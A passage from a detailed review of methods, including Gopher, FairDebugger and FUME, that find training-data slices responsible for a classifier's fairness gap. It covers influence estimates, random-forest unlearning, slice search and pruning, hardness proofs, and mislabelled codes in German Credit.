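where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This is the first-order estimate with a single number in place of H⁻¹, so it treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Somebody also has to choose η. In the example of the mean, η = 1 gives 0.42 again, while η = 0.1 gives 0.492. Pradhan and colleagues write at one point that this method is more accurate than second-order influence, but in their German Credit experiment it was less accurate. They mainly use it to work out the effect of editing records instead of deleting them.

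Influence functions were up to 10,000 times faster than retraining when Pradhan and colleagues deleted up to 10% of German Credit. They remained fast when the researchers copied the dataset 1,600 times to get 1.6 million records. But these timings exclude calculating the gradients and the Hessian beforehand. For the neural network on the census data, that preparation took about 1,800 seconds, and finding the top three slices took another 56. At ten seconds per retraining, Gopher saves time only if the search covers more than about 185 slices. A search can easily exceed that number, since German Credit alone gave Gopher 371 candidates with two conditions.

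Neural networks are a more serious problem. On the census data, Pradhan and colleagues found that second-order estimates "greatly underestimated" the effect of removing slices. Basu and colleagues had found the same with a network of two hidden layers, where neither estimate correlated significantly with retraining. A weak correlation also makes the ranking of slices unreliable, whereas underestimating every slice by the same proportion would not change it. Gopher may therefore have missed better slices, which may be one reason a decision tree found a census slice that removed more of the gap per record than any of Gopher's top three. The reductions reported for Gopher's top slices are not affected, because they come from retraining.

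### Updating a random forest

A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no tests. Deleting a borrower's record from the training data may change nothing, or it may replace a test near the top of the tree and everything below it. No gradient describes this, so FairDebugger and FUME rely on machine unlearning, a field that developed largely in response to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data.

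The strictest form is exact unlearning. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines it, for a learning algorithm A and an unlearning algorithm U, by the condition

P(U(D, S, A(D))) = P(A(D∖S))

P is the probability distribution over models, since many learning algorithms make random choices. Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the condition. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduces DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, which satisfy it with much less computation.

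An ordinary tree chooses each test greedily, taking the one that best separates the labels. The Gini index is a common measure of this separation. Each test splits the records at a node into two branches. If a share g of the records in a branch are good risks, the index for that branch is 1 − g² − (1 − g)². The index for the test is the average over both branches, weighted by their size, and a lower value means better separation.

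Suppose 20 borrowers reach a node, 10 good risks and 10 bad ones, and the tree can split them by age or by home ownership.

| | Good and bad risks in the two branches | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Age, before deletion | 8 and 2; 2 and 8 | 0.32 |
| Home ownership, before deletion | 7 and 2; 3 and 8 | 0.37 |
| Age, after deletion | 5 and 2; 2 and 8 | 0.36 |
| Home ownership, after deletion | 7 and 2; 0 and 8 | 0.18 |

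At first the tree splits by age. If the bank deletes three older borrowers who were good risks and did not own homes, home ownership becomes the better test. Everything below this node then has to be rebuilt, and the tree relies less on age.

DaRE uses the fact that the table contains only counts. Each greedy node stores the number of records and the number of positive labels on either side of every candidate test. To delete a borrower, the program follows that borrower's path down the tree, subtracts one from the relevant counts and recalculates the indexes at each node. If the chosen test is still the best, the program moves on to the next node. Otherwise, it rebuilds the subtree below that node from lists of training records stored at the leaves and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

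Rebuilding takes the most computation near the top of a tree, where a subtree contains most of the data. DaRE can therefore fill the top few layers with random nodes, which split on a random feature at a random threshold between that feature's lowest and highest values. Such a node has to change only when deletions leave one of its branches empty. For the greedy nodes below, DaRE also considers only a random selection of features and thresholds, so it has fewer counts to store and fewer alternatives that could score better than the chosen test after a deletion.

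Brophy and Lowd counted how many records DaRE could delete in the time that retraining takes to delete one. The average over 14 datasets was 257 without random nodes, and as high as 1,272 with them. On a physics dataset with 11 million records, retraining took 1.3 hours and deleting a record from DaRE took 0.28 seconds. When they picked each deletion to be the most disruptive of 1,000 candidates, the averages fell to between 52 and 263. Without random nodes, DaRE forests took up 10 to 113 times as much memory as ordinary ones.

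But these speeds are for single records, and a slice contains many. A slice with 5% of the census data has about 2,260 records. If 257 deletions take as long as one retraining, deleting these records one by one would take almost nine times as long as retraining the forest. Surve and Pradhan therefore adapt the procedure for FUME to go through all the nodes that a slice affects, update their counts and rebuild subtrees where necessary. When the tree's structure doesn't change, they give the same formula for the time to delete a slice as for a single record. This seems too optimistic, since a large slice affects many more nodes than a single record does.

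FUME's complete search took 131 seconds on German Credit, 688 seconds on the census data and about 2.4 hours on a survey of 140,000 Californians. Surve and Pradhan don't report how long the same searches would have taken with retraining. For FairDebugger, they also timed searches with other fairness measures, and the choice of measure made little difference. On German Credit, the times ranged from 131 to 141 seconds.

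FUME explains a DaRE forest, but Anne's bank may be using an ordinary one. DaRE leaves out bootstrapping, the usual practice of training each tree on a random resample of the data, and the upper nodes of its trees may be random. Brophy and Lowd found that DaRE forests with random nodes typically stayed within 1% of the test error of those without. But two forests with similar error rates can have different fairness gaps, so Anne should check that the DaRE forest shows the disparity she wants to explain.

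### Why does an exact method disagree with retraining?

Surve and Pradhan tested FUME's estimates on 1,000 random sets of German Credit records and 1,000 slices described by conjunctions. For each set or slice, they compared the fairness gap after unlearning with the gap after retraining from scratch. The two gaps were close in most cases, for small, medium and large sets of records and for three fairness measures. They report that the method is correct for slices with up to 5% support, but that differences reach 25% for slices with 5% to 15% support.

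This is puzzling if DaRE is exact. Surve and Pradhan emphasise that deleting records from a DaRE forest gives "exactly the same model" as retraining, a phrase from Brophy and Lowd. But Brophy and Lowd's formal definition only requires deletion and retraining to produce each possible forest with the same probability. Two DaRE forests trained on identical data with different random choices will differ, usually with somewhat different fairness gaps. An unlearned forest and a retrained one can differ in the same way.

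On a dataset as small as German Credit, such differences are easily large enough to matter. Suppose the bank holds back 200 people for testing, 82 of them younger than 45, and the gap in approval rates is 10 points. If one forest approves a single younger applicant whom the other rejects, the gap changes by 1.2 points, or 12% of its size. Two such applicants can change the gap by almost 25%.

The direction of the errors also fits this explanation. Surve and Pradhan report that FairDebugger's errors range from −25% to 25%, and random differences should produce errors in both directions. A flaw in the method would be more likely to push the estimates in one direction.

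Randomness does not easily explain why the estimates are more accurate for small slices. If Surve and Pradhan retrained with new random choices each time, the results should vary about as much for small slices as for larger ones. They may have reused the same random choices, in which case deleting a few records would change little and the two forests would stay almost identical. The errors could also come from the procedure for deleting slices, since Brophy and Lowd prove exactness only for their own deletion procedure, not for Surve and Pradhan's adaptation of it.

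Deleting a slice, retraining the forest 20 times with different random choices, and measuring how much the fairness gap varies would help settle this. If the gap varies by 25%, the random choices are a sufficient explanation. Surve and Pradhan don't report such an experiment. They cite Brophy and Lowd's 1% figure as the effect of deleting a record on a model's performance, but that figure compares forests with and without random nodes before any deletions.

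Until someone runs the experiment, it seems best to treat training randomness as the likely main cause and FUME's individual estimates as noisy. FUME's top five slices for German Credit remove between 90% and 98% of the gap, so even a third of a 25% error could change their order. Searching many slices makes the problem worse, because the slice with the highest of 1,000 noisy estimates probably ranks first partly by luck. Anne could cut the random error to about a third by unlearning the same slice from ten independently trained forests and averaging the results.

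### Newer methods for forests

Averaging over ten forests takes ten times as much computation, so faster unlearning would help, but some fast methods don't suit slices. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) describes SISA, an exact method that divides the training data into shards and trains a model on each, so that deleting a record means retraining only one model. But a slice of 50 records spread at random over ten shards will almost certainly include records from all ten, and then every model must be retrained. HedgeCut, an earlier method for tree ensembles, can remove only about 0.1% of a dataset, which is one person in German Credit.

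*DYNFRS* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts each record into only a fraction q of the trees, such as a tenth, so deleting the record doesn't change the other trees. When a deletion changes the best test at a node, the program marks the node and waits to rebuild until a prediction passes through it. It then rebuilds only the path that the prediction needs. Wang and colleagues report that their method is 4,000 to 1.5 million times faster than retraining. It is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods when deleting records one at a time, but only several times faster when deleting them in batches.

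The batch figure is the relevant one for slices. The first idea loses most of its benefit there, because even with q = 0.1 a slice of 50 records will reach almost every tree. The second should still help, because measuring a fairness gap only requires predictions for the test records, so the forest never needs to rebuild branches that none of them reach. Surve and Pradhan designed FUME so that other unlearning methods can replace DaRE, and this method looks like a good candidate. Wang and colleagues also define exactness by equal distributions, so their forests would still vary from one training run to the next.

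Other methods are approximate. *FUTURE* (2025) aims to come close to the retrained tree ensemble without training a new one. This is risky for finding slices. The random differences between exact forests shrink when Anne averages over several of them, but an approximate method could leave traces of the deleted slice in every forest, and averaging wouldn't remove that error.

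## How are the possible slices searched?

Estimating the effect of one slice usually takes a fraction of a second, but the number of slices grows very quickly with the number of conditions. If a dataset has 20 features with five values each, and every condition has the form "feature = value", there are 100 slices with one condition, 4,750 with two, 142,500 with three and over three million with four. With no limit on the number of conditions, there are 6²⁰ − 1 descriptions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, because each feature is either set to one of its five values or left out.

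Pradhan and colleagues measured this growth on German Credit by letting Gopher use longer and longer conjunctions.

| Conditions | Candidate slices | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 371 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 13,625 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 36,704 | 269 |
| 6 | 62,955 | 1,472 |

The search time grows faster than the number of candidates. Going from five conditions to six increases the number of candidates by 72% but makes the search take more than five times as long. This is probably because Gopher builds long slices by comparing pairs of shorter ones, and 36,704 slices form about 674 million pairs.

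### Building slices one condition at a time

Gopher, FairDebugger and FUME all base their search on Apriori, a 1990s algorithm for finding products that shoppers often buy together. If only 4% of shoppers buy jam, no more than 4% can buy both jam and bread. Apriori therefore starts with single products, drops the rare ones and combines only the rest.

Gopher starts with single conditions, which require a feature to be equal to, below or above a given value. It forms all three for each value of each feature in the training data. A feature such as the loan amount could have hundreds of values, so the user can first sort them into bins. Binning also prevents near-duplicates like "hours < 40" and "hours < 42". But no slice can then be more precise than the bins. If an error affects borrowers aged 38 to 52 and the only boundary is at 45, no condition on age will match that range.

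The program then merges slices. "Female and renting" and "female and unemployed" share one condition, so they can form "female, renting and unemployed". In general, two slices with m − 1 conditions each can merge if they share m − 2 of them. The program skips contradictory slices, such as people who are both under 50 and over 70.

It also skips slices below a minimum support and never builds longer ones from them. This pruning loses only slices that the user has already ruled out. Pradhan and colleagues argue that very small slices are unlikely to reveal systematic problems. When they lowered the minimum to 1%, the small slices did not reduce the gap by much, and slices with about 27% support dominated the results.

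FUME also has a maximum support, usually 15%, since deleting a large part of the data may be undesirable. A slice above the maximum can't appear in the results, but FUME still builds longer conjunctions from it. Otherwise it would have missed its top slice for the census data, men with a bachelor's degree. They make up 11.7% of the records, while all men make up about two thirds.

### Why responsibility is harder to search than error

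A similar rule can't be used for responsibility, though it would save much more work. A slice with a low R can contain a slice with a high R, so the program can't discard everything inside a slice just because its R is low. Surve and Pradhan ran FUME on a survey of medical spending, where the classifier predicts who will use a lot of medical care. Deleting everyone with a cancer diagnosis (6.17% of the records) shrank the gap between racial groups by 71.5%. Deleting only the people with cancer who didn't have chronic bronchitis (5.86%) shrank it by 80.8%. Some of this difference may be noise, but a smaller deletion can easily have a larger effect if the records it leaves in were narrowing the gap.

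Surve and Pradhan's explanation is that fairness measures are not additive. Responsibility can't be added across groups the way errors can. If a classifier makes 30 mistakes on older women and 50 on older men, it makes 80 on older people. But suppose it can learn a link between age and good credit from either group. If one group is deleted, the classifier can still learn the link from the other, so R might be 0.10 for each group but 0.70 for both together.

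Additivity would not be enough, though, because Apriori also relies on counts never being negative. A slice can mix records that widen the gap with records that narrow it, and their effects can cancel. If the women in a slice have R = 0.30 and the men have R = −0.30, then with additive effects the whole slice has R = 0, and a program that discarded it would miss the subgroup of women.

Tools that search for errors avoid both problems. Slice Finder, for example, doesn't change the classifier, so it can calculate the loss on each record once and then average over any slice. Error rates are also easy to bound. If a slice contains 12 mistakes and the user wants slices of at least 50 records, no large enough slice inside it can have an error rate above 12/50, or 24%.

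Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022) point out in *AutoSlicer* that Slice Finder only handles measures that are averages over individual records, such as loss and accuracy. SliceLine, which turns the search into matrix calculations so that many machines can share the work, has the same limitation. Their system, AutoSlicer, accepts other common performance measures. DivExplorer checks every slice above a minimum support and compares rates, such as the false positive rate, with those for the whole dataset. None of these tools has to work out what the classifier would have been like if trained without the slice.

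A similar bound does exist for first-order influence estimates, because they simply add up the records' scores. Write P(S) for the sum of only the positive scores in S. Then

estimated R(S′) ≤ P(S) for every slice S′ inside S

so a program could safely discard S whenever P(S) is too small to be of interest. The bound may be too loose to save much time, because a large slice will usually contain many positive scores. It also doesn't hold for the more accurate second-order estimates, which depend on the slice as a whole. Gopher, FairDebugger and FUME use rules of thumb instead.

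### Rules for discarding slices

Gopher compares each new slice S with its parents, the two slices S₁ and S₂ that it came from. It keeps S only if

R(S) > R(S₁) and R(S) > R(S₂)

FUME has five rules:

1. Discard contradictory descriptions.
2. Discard slices below the minimum support, and don't report those above the maximum.
3. Stop at a maximum number of conditions, which the user chooses.
4. Discard a slice if its R is lower than that of either parent.
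5. Discard a slice if its R is not positive.

The first three rules only remove slices that the user doesn't want. The last two are guesses about where the good slices are. (Surve and Pradhan's printed versions of these two would keep the wrong slices, because their formula gives helpful slices a negative score and the rules treat positive scores as helpful. The published results suggest that the program does what they intended.)

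If effects were additive, a parent's R would equal the child's R plus the R of the records the child leaves out, so the child could have a higher R than the parent only if those records had a negative R. Gopher's rule would therefore reject a longer description that leaves out only records with no effect on the gap, even though it locates the harmful records more precisely.

This makes the candidate counts for Gopher puzzling. Its 29 single conditions form only 406 pairs, so 371 candidates is almost all of them. It seems unlikely that nearly every pair had a higher R than both of its parents. Pradhan and colleagues may have counted the slices before applying the rule, or switched it off for the timing test.

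Slice Finder has the opposite rule. It adds conditions only to slices that are not bad enough to report, so its users see the broadest description of a problem. This suits Chung and colleagues, who prefer large slices with few conditions.

Surve and Pradhan report how much FUME's rules narrow the search on German Credit. The last column of the table is a simple count of the ways to choose that many conditions from 69.

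| Conditions | "Possible" slices in Surve and Pradhan | Slices explored | Ways to choose from 69 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 59 | 69 |
| 2 | 2,346 | 1,322 | 2,346 |
| 3 | 873,181 | 502 | 52,394 |
| 4 | 125,751 | 416 | 864,501 |

They conclude that FUME pruned 99.94% of the slices with three conditions, using 873,181 as the total. But that is the number of pairs that 1,322 slices can form, and most of those pairs can't merge because they have no condition in common. With the correct total, FUME explored about 1% of the slices with three conditions and 0.05% of those with four.

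FUME searched slices with two conditions much more thoroughly than longer ones, exploring over half of all pairs. Surve and Pradhan list 25 top slices for statistical parity, five for each of five datasets, and all of them have one or two conditions. Perhaps the harmful records do fit very short descriptions, but this may also be because FUME tested very few longer ones.

### Good slices that the rules discard

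Suppose renters make up 30% of the bank's records and have R = 0.40, while female renters make up 10% and have R = 0.36. Gopher discards the female-renter slice because 0.36 is less than 0.40, even though deleting it achieves almost as much as deleting all renters and removes only a third as many records. Gopher ranks its results by R divided by support, which is 0.36/0.10 = 3.6 for female renters and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for all renters. It therefore discards a slice that it would rank well above the parent.

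Pradhan and colleagues state the rule in terms of R, but in their worked example they discard a slice because its ratio is lower than those of its parents. A program that compared ratios would keep the female renters. FUME's fourth rule has the same weakness as Gopher's stated rule. It is also unclear how FUME applies the rule to the children of slices above the maximum support, because its published pseudocode never estimates R for those slices.

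FairDebugger partly solves this problem by letting the user choose a "per instance" comparison, which divides each slice's effect by its size before comparing child and parent. If effects were additive, the ratio for a slice would be a weighted average of the ratios for its parts, so at least one part would always have a ratio at least as high as the whole slice's. But more slices survive, and the search takes longer. FairDebugger also still ranks its final list by R alone, which would put all renters above female renters. Surve and Pradhan don't report how the results differ between the two comparisons, and they don't mention the option in their description of FUME.

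Comparing ratios doesn't help when an effect appears only where three conditions meet. Suppose a faulty form affected borrowers who were female, renting and self-employed, and deleting them would give R = 0.45. The other records happen to push the gap in different directions, so the results are:

| Slices | R of each |
|---|---|
| Female; renting; self-employed | 0.05 |
| Any two of these conditions | −0.02 |
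| All three conditions | 0.45 |

Gopher, FairDebugger and FUME would all discard the slices with two conditions. They can build the slice with three conditions only by merging two of those, so they would never test it. This happens only with an unlucky combination of effects, and the published experiments don't show how common it is.

On a small dataset, Anne could switch off the last two rules. FUME took 131 seconds on German Credit. If that time covers the 2,299 slices in the table, each slice took about 0.06 seconds, and testing every three-condition slice would take less than an hour.

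AutoSlicer keeps a queue of slices that are not yet significant and adds conditions to the most promising ones first, until it has used up its budget. On census data, it found 374 slices with significantly poor performance in about 51,000 seconds of processor time, while a level-by-level search found 316 in 213,000 seconds. For larger datasets, a program that looks for responsible slices could use a similar queue, ordered by R divided by support, so that a low R would delay a slice but not rule it out.

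### Choosing which slices to report

Pradhan and colleagues call the ratio that Gopher uses for ranking "interestingness":

U(S) = R(S) / support(S)

For the older women in German Credit, U = 0.552/0.05, or about 11. Small slices can reach much higher scores than large ones, so the results depend heavily on the minimum support. Gopher's top three slices for German Credit have between 5% and 6.3% support, just above the minimum of 5%. A minimum of 10% would have excluded all three.

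Errors in the estimates can also distort the ranking. On the census data, deleting all married people, about 47% of the records, removes the gap almost completely. An R close to 1 with 47% support gives U ≈ 2.1, while the three slices that Gopher returned score only 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8 when calculated from the retrained models. Married people should therefore have come first, although Pradhan and colleagues write that such slices don't make the top three because their interestingness is low. They were probably left out because Gopher ranked the slices by its estimates, which were far too low for this neural network.

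Slices with high scores often describe nearly the same people in different words. To avoid repetition, Gopher calculates how much of a new slice S lies inside a slice T that is already on the list:

C(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S|

Gopher goes down the ranking and skips any slice for which this share exceeds a threshold. On German Credit, this step takes less than a tenth of a second. The result depends on the order of the slices. If S contains 50 people and T contains the same 50 plus another 50, then C(S, T) = 1 but C(T, S) = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, Gopher would accept T after S but not S after T. Since U favours small slices, the smaller one will often come first, and the list may then include a broader version of the same finding.

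FUME ranks slices by R alone and does not filter out overlapping slices. Four of its top five slices for the medical survey consist of people with a cancer diagnosis, and three of those four slices add a condition such as "no emphysema". The broadest of the four contains the other three, so the top five contain at most two distinct findings.

None of these steps deals with the risk that a slice ranks highly by chance. To reduce this risk, Slice Finder reports a slice only if the model's loss on it is significantly higher than on the other records and the difference is large compared with the usual variation between records. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so Slice Finder uses α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each significant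 result.

Gopher and FUME have no such safeguard, although FUME explored over 2,000 slices on German Credit. They can't adopt Slice Finder's test directly, because a fairness gap is not an average over records. But Liu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling the evaluation data 20 times, and Anne could do the same with the forest's predictions before and after unlearning. This would show her how much R depends on which applicants are in the test data, but not how much it depends on the randomness in training the forest.

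### Other ways to search

Pradhan and colleagues also searched without the lattice, by fitting a decision tree to the training records' first-order influence scores. For the top k slices, they choose the k nodes with the largest total influence from the first k levels below the root. Because they rank nodes by total influence rather than influence per record, the tree tends to favour larger slices than Gopher does.

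The tree depends heavily on its first split, which changed with the software library. The top two slices were consistent with Gopher's when the classifier was trained with PyTorch, but had four conditions each when it was trained with scikit-learn. The two libraries probably produced slightly different classifiers, and so slightly different influence scores. When two features are almost equally good for the first split, a tiny difference in scores can change which one is chosen, and then every path below changes.

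A lattice search should be more stable because it has no first split, but a small change in R can still reverse a comparison between child and parent. Pradhan and colleagues don't report whether Gopher's own slices were the same with both libraries.

Gabbay, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, search in the opposite direction, from long descriptions to short ones. Their system, SubCure, tests causal estimates instead of classifiers. For example, they estimate from US survey data that not having a disability raises annual wages by $8,774 on average. SubCure looks for a small slice whose deletion would raise this estimate to about $12,000. If it finds one, the estimate depends heavily on a small part of the data.

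SubCure starts from a description that specifies every feature except the supposed cause and the outcome. In its version of German Credit, this description has 15 conditions and will often fit only one person. SubCure then removes one condition at a time, which makes the slice grow, and recalculates the estimate after each step. It stops when the estimate reaches the target, and starts again from another description if the slice exceeds 20% of the data. It makes up to 1,000 of these random walks, and is more likely to remove a condition if removing it moved the estimate in the right direction on earlier walks.

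SubCure doesn't compare slices with their parents, so it can find a combination of three conditions even when every shorter description looks useless. But it returns the first slice that reaches the target, which may not be the smallest or the easiest to understand. In a survey of software developers, one version of SubCure reduced the estimated effect of higher education on salary by deleting a slice with five conditions: American men aged 25 to 34 who were not students and had no dependents.

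Random walks can also miss good slices. In tests on synthetic data with a single best slice, SubCure sometimes failed to find it. On German Credit, SubCure found no slice below the size limit that would bring the estimated effect of home ownership on credit risk to zero, although one slice reduced the effect by more than half. We can't tell whether a better slice exists, because Gabbay and colleagues found an exhaustive search impractical even on this small dataset.

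### Is the problem hard in principle?

Gabbay and colleagues prove that SubCure's problem is NP-complete. This means a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

They first consider deleting any set of records, whether or not it can be described. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. For example, if the numbers are 1, 3 and 5 and the target is 4, the dataset has four treated people, with outcomes 1, 3, 5 and −4, and three untreated people, all with outcome 0. The estimated effect is the treated average minus the untreated average, or 5/4. Deleting the person with outcome 5 brings it to zero, because 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, which also means that 1 and 3 add up to the target. A fast method for choosing which records to delete would therefore solve subset-sum problems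 quickly.

The proof extends to slices by adding one feature per record, which is 1 for that record and 0 for all others. A conjunction can then pick out any set of records by requiring a 0 on the added feature of every record outside the set. So finding the best slice is at least as hard as finding the best set of records. This step works for any measure, and would apply to a fairness gap if the classifier did not train on the added features.

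However, the proofs don't show that the problem Gopher and FUME try to solve is hard. The first proof relies on outcomes that can be arbitrarily large numbers. If the outcome is yes or no and there are no other variables to adjust for, the estimate depends only on how many treated and untreated people have each outcome. A program can quickly try every combination of those four counts.

The second proof relies on extremely long descriptions. Picking out 50 records from 1,000 would take 950 conditions, but Anne wants descriptions with only two or three. With 69 conditions to choose from, there are at most 54,809 slices with three conditions or fewer, and a program can test them all. For any fixed limit on length, the number of slices grows only as a power of the number of available conditions.

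Another hardness result concerns finding the people whom a classifier disadvantages. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) considers an auditor who has a fixed classifier and a large family of describable groups, and wants to find a group that the classifier treats unequally. It proves that, for statistical parity and false positive rates, this problem is equivalent to agnostic learning, which is the problem of finding the rule in a family that best predicts some labels when there may be no rule that predicts them perfectly.

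The connection is easiest to see when a classifier rejects exactly half of all applicants. Treat the description of a group as a rule that predicts rejection for everyone in the group and approval for everyone else, and let e be the error rate of this rule. Then

P(in group and rejected) − P(in group) × P(rejected) = 1/4 − e/2

The left side measures how many more group members the classifier rejects than it would at the average rate. For example, suppose the classifier rejects 500 of 1,000 applicants, including 150 of the 200 people in a group. The left side is then 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The rule is wrong about the 50 approved members and the 350 rejected people outside the group, so e = 0.4, and the right side is also 0.05. The group with the most excess rejections is therefore the one whose description best predicts rejection. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024)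 analyses this relationship more carefully and proves that even determining whether a disadvantaged group exists, without naming it, is hard.

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case for almost every family of rules, so this kind of auditing is too. But this result is about test slices and doesn't involve deleting training data, so it doesn't prove that finding the responsible training slice is hard. Auditors may also still succeed in practice, since many heuristics solve learning problems on real data that are hard in the worst case, and *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* uses such heuristics for auditing. If descriptions have only two or three conditions, an auditor can still check every group.

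The computation needed to test each slice is a more immediate obstacle for Gopher and FUME than worst-case hardness. This is especially true for FUME, which has to update a whole forest for every slice.

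## What slices have been found, and do they point to real flaws in the data?

Pradhan and colleagues ran Gopher on German Credit, census income data and New York police stop records. Surve and Pradhan ran FairDebugger on the same three datasets with random forests. For FUME, they added a newer census survey and a medical spending survey. FUME's statistical parity results for the three shared datasets match FairDebugger's to the second decimal place, so they don't count as a replication.

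Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Gopher correctly identifies known sources of bias, and Surve and Pradhan conclude that their slices agree with earlier studies. Checking these conclusions requires looking at the records in each slice. The tables below measure fairness by statistical parity, and only Surve and Pradhan report how accuracy changed.

### German Credit

| System and model | Slice | Support | Gap removed | Accuracy change |
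|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, logistic regression | Age at least 45, female | 5.0% | 55.2% | – |
| | Age at least 45, male, all credits paid back duly | 6.3% | 35.8% | – |
| | No other debtors, employed 1 to 4 years, installment rate 4%, resident 2 years | 5.1% | 14.8% | – |
| FairDebugger, random forest | Checking account below 0 DM, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% | −3.4% |
| | Savings of 100 to 500 DM, skilled employee | 7.1% | 95.6% | −1.4% |
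| | Installment plan at another bank, no other debtors | 12.0% | 93.4% | −0.7% |
| | No checking account, no known property | 5.3% | 91.2% | 0 |
| | Renting, female and divorced, separated or married | 10.0% | 89.9% | −2.7% |

Gopher and FairDebugger have no slice in common. Gopher's top two use age, while none of FairDebugger's five do. Changing the fairness measure matters just as much. For predictive parity, FairDebugger's best slice, older people in management or other highly qualified jobs (10% support), removes only 25.3% of the gap. For equalized odds, each of its top five slices removes 100%, including people with a large loan and an overdrawn checking account (6.4% support).

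Surve and Pradhan try to explain these slices by comparing the share of good risks in each age group. In the top slice, 70% of older people and 57% of younger people are good risks, so they argue that deleting the slice weakens the link between age and good credit. But the difference in the whole dataset is 10.2 points. If the slice has the same mix of ages as the rest of the data, deleting it lowers that difference to about 10.1 points, which can hardly account for a 97.8% fall in the forest's gap. In their second slice, the difference is only about 8 points, so deleting it should make the overall difference slightly larger.

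Almost all the accuracy figures are multiples of 0.685%, or 1/146, and the supports are multiples of 1/800. This fits a split into 800 training records and 200 test records, of which the forest classified 146 correctly. That is an accuracy of 73%, far below the 91% in the story about Anne. Approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers are good risks.

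Approving everyone would also reduce the equalized odds gap to exactly zero. Five slices each remove 100% of this gap when deleted. After deleting each of three of them, the forest got about 142 people right, close to the score for approving everyone. It may therefore have approved everyone in those cases, but Surve and Pradhan don't report how many people it approved. This can't explain all five results, because deleting one of the slices raised the number of correct predictions to 148.

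### What the German Credit descriptions refer to

The usual version of this dataset has "severe errors in the coding information", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), which offers a corrected version. The errors are in the meanings given for the codes. For example, a record may contain the code 4 for housing or property, and a separate table lists what 4 means.

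Sex is the worst case for Gopher. The dataset has no column for it, only one that combines sex with marital status. The UCI Machine Learning Repository explains that single men and women who are not single share a code, so nobody can recover sex from this column. The old table describes that shared code as female and the code for single women as male. Gopher's top slice, "age at least 45 and female", therefore probably includes older single men and leaves out older single women. The 40 or so people in this slice may well affect the model, but it is wrong to describe them as older women.

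Fairness software has this error built in. AIF360's *german dataset*, the loading code in a popular toolkit, by default lists sex as a protected feature and drops the original column for personal status. Users therefore see a column for sex with no sign of the problem.

Several of FairDebugger's descriptions have similar problems. Surve and Pradhan cite the repository's 2017 release, which predates the correction, and use the old wording. The next table compares that wording with the corrected codes that Grömping published in *South German Credit Data* (2019).

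| Old description | Corrected description |
|---|---|
| Checking account below 0 DM | No checking account |
| No checking account | Checking account with at least 200 DM, or a regular salary |
| Savings of 100 to 500 DM | Savings below 100 DM |
| Unknown or no property | Real estate |
| Renting | Living rent-free |
| Female and divorced, separated or married | The same women, or single men |

According to the corrected codes, the people in FairDebugger's fourth slice have money in the bank and own real estate, although the slice is described as people with no checking account and no known property. An analyst relying on that description would mistake some of the bank's richest customers for its poorest when investigating why they distort the model.

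Credit history has the same problem. klaR's *Statlog German Credit*, the help page of a statistics package, still lists the old labels. Under these labels, 89 people had paid back all their earlier credits, but only 40% of them repaid the new one. Of the 293 people with a "critical account", 83% repaid. It would be strange for a bad credit history to predict repayment so well. In the corrected version, those 293 people had paid back all their credits at this bank.

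This reverses the meaning of another FairDebugger slice, people with one to four years in their job and a "critical account", which removes 20.8% of the predictive parity gap. It also raises doubts about Gopher's second slice, about 50 men over 45 who had paid back all their credits, because only 89 people of any age or sex had done so under the old labels. Pradhan and colleagues may have regrouped or relabelled the categories.

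Wrong labels don't affect the measured reductions, because the computer deletes records by their codes, not their labels. A slice can therefore pass the remove-and-retrain test even if its description is false. The error matters only when a person reasons from the description, which is the purpose of having one.

The age groups are uncertain too. Surve and Pradhan put the dividing line at 45 and report that 41.1% of the people are younger. But three quarters of the people in German Credit are 42 or younger, so a line at 45 would put more than 75% in the younger group. The median age is 33, so a line at about 30 would fit the reported share much better. AIF360 puts the line at 25 by default. Researchers who use these different lines all report an "age gap" on German Credit, but they compare different groups.

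The slices may not point to wrong labels for credit risk. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, borrowers are labelled a good risk if they kept to the credit contract and a bad risk if they did not. The labels therefore record what borrowers did, whereas Anne hoped to find borrowers whom someone had misjudged. The older people in Gopher's top slices may mostly have the label "low credit risk" because they repaid.

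The sample has a clearer flaw. It comes from credits granted between 1973 and 1975, so it excludes applicants the bank turned down, and whoever assembled it heavily oversampled bad loans. The oversampling inflates the difference between age groups. If only 5% of the bank's real loans went bad, weighting the sample to match would give about 4.1% bad loans among older people and 6.5% among younger people, a difference of 2.4 points instead of 10.2. No slice described by age, sex or savings can reveal this, because the oversampling affects every bad loan.

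### Census income

The census income data, usually called Adult, come from a 1994 US survey. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the gap is between men and women.

| System and model | Slice | Support | Gap removed | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, neural network | Male, bachelor's degree, private sector | 7.9% | 12.0% | – |
| | Female, divorced or separated, age at least 45 | 6.3% | 11.0% | – |
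| | Female, some college, not a husband or wife | 7.4% | 6.0% | – |
| FairDebugger, random forest | Male, bachelor's degree | 11.7% | 51.9% | +1.5% |
| | Sales job, middle-aged | 6.5% | 36.4% | +1.0% |
| | Clerical job | 12.3% | 35.5% | −1.9% |
| | Middle-aged, self-employed | 6.0% | 34.4% | −2.3% |
| | Unmarried | 10.6% | 34.4% | −1.1% |

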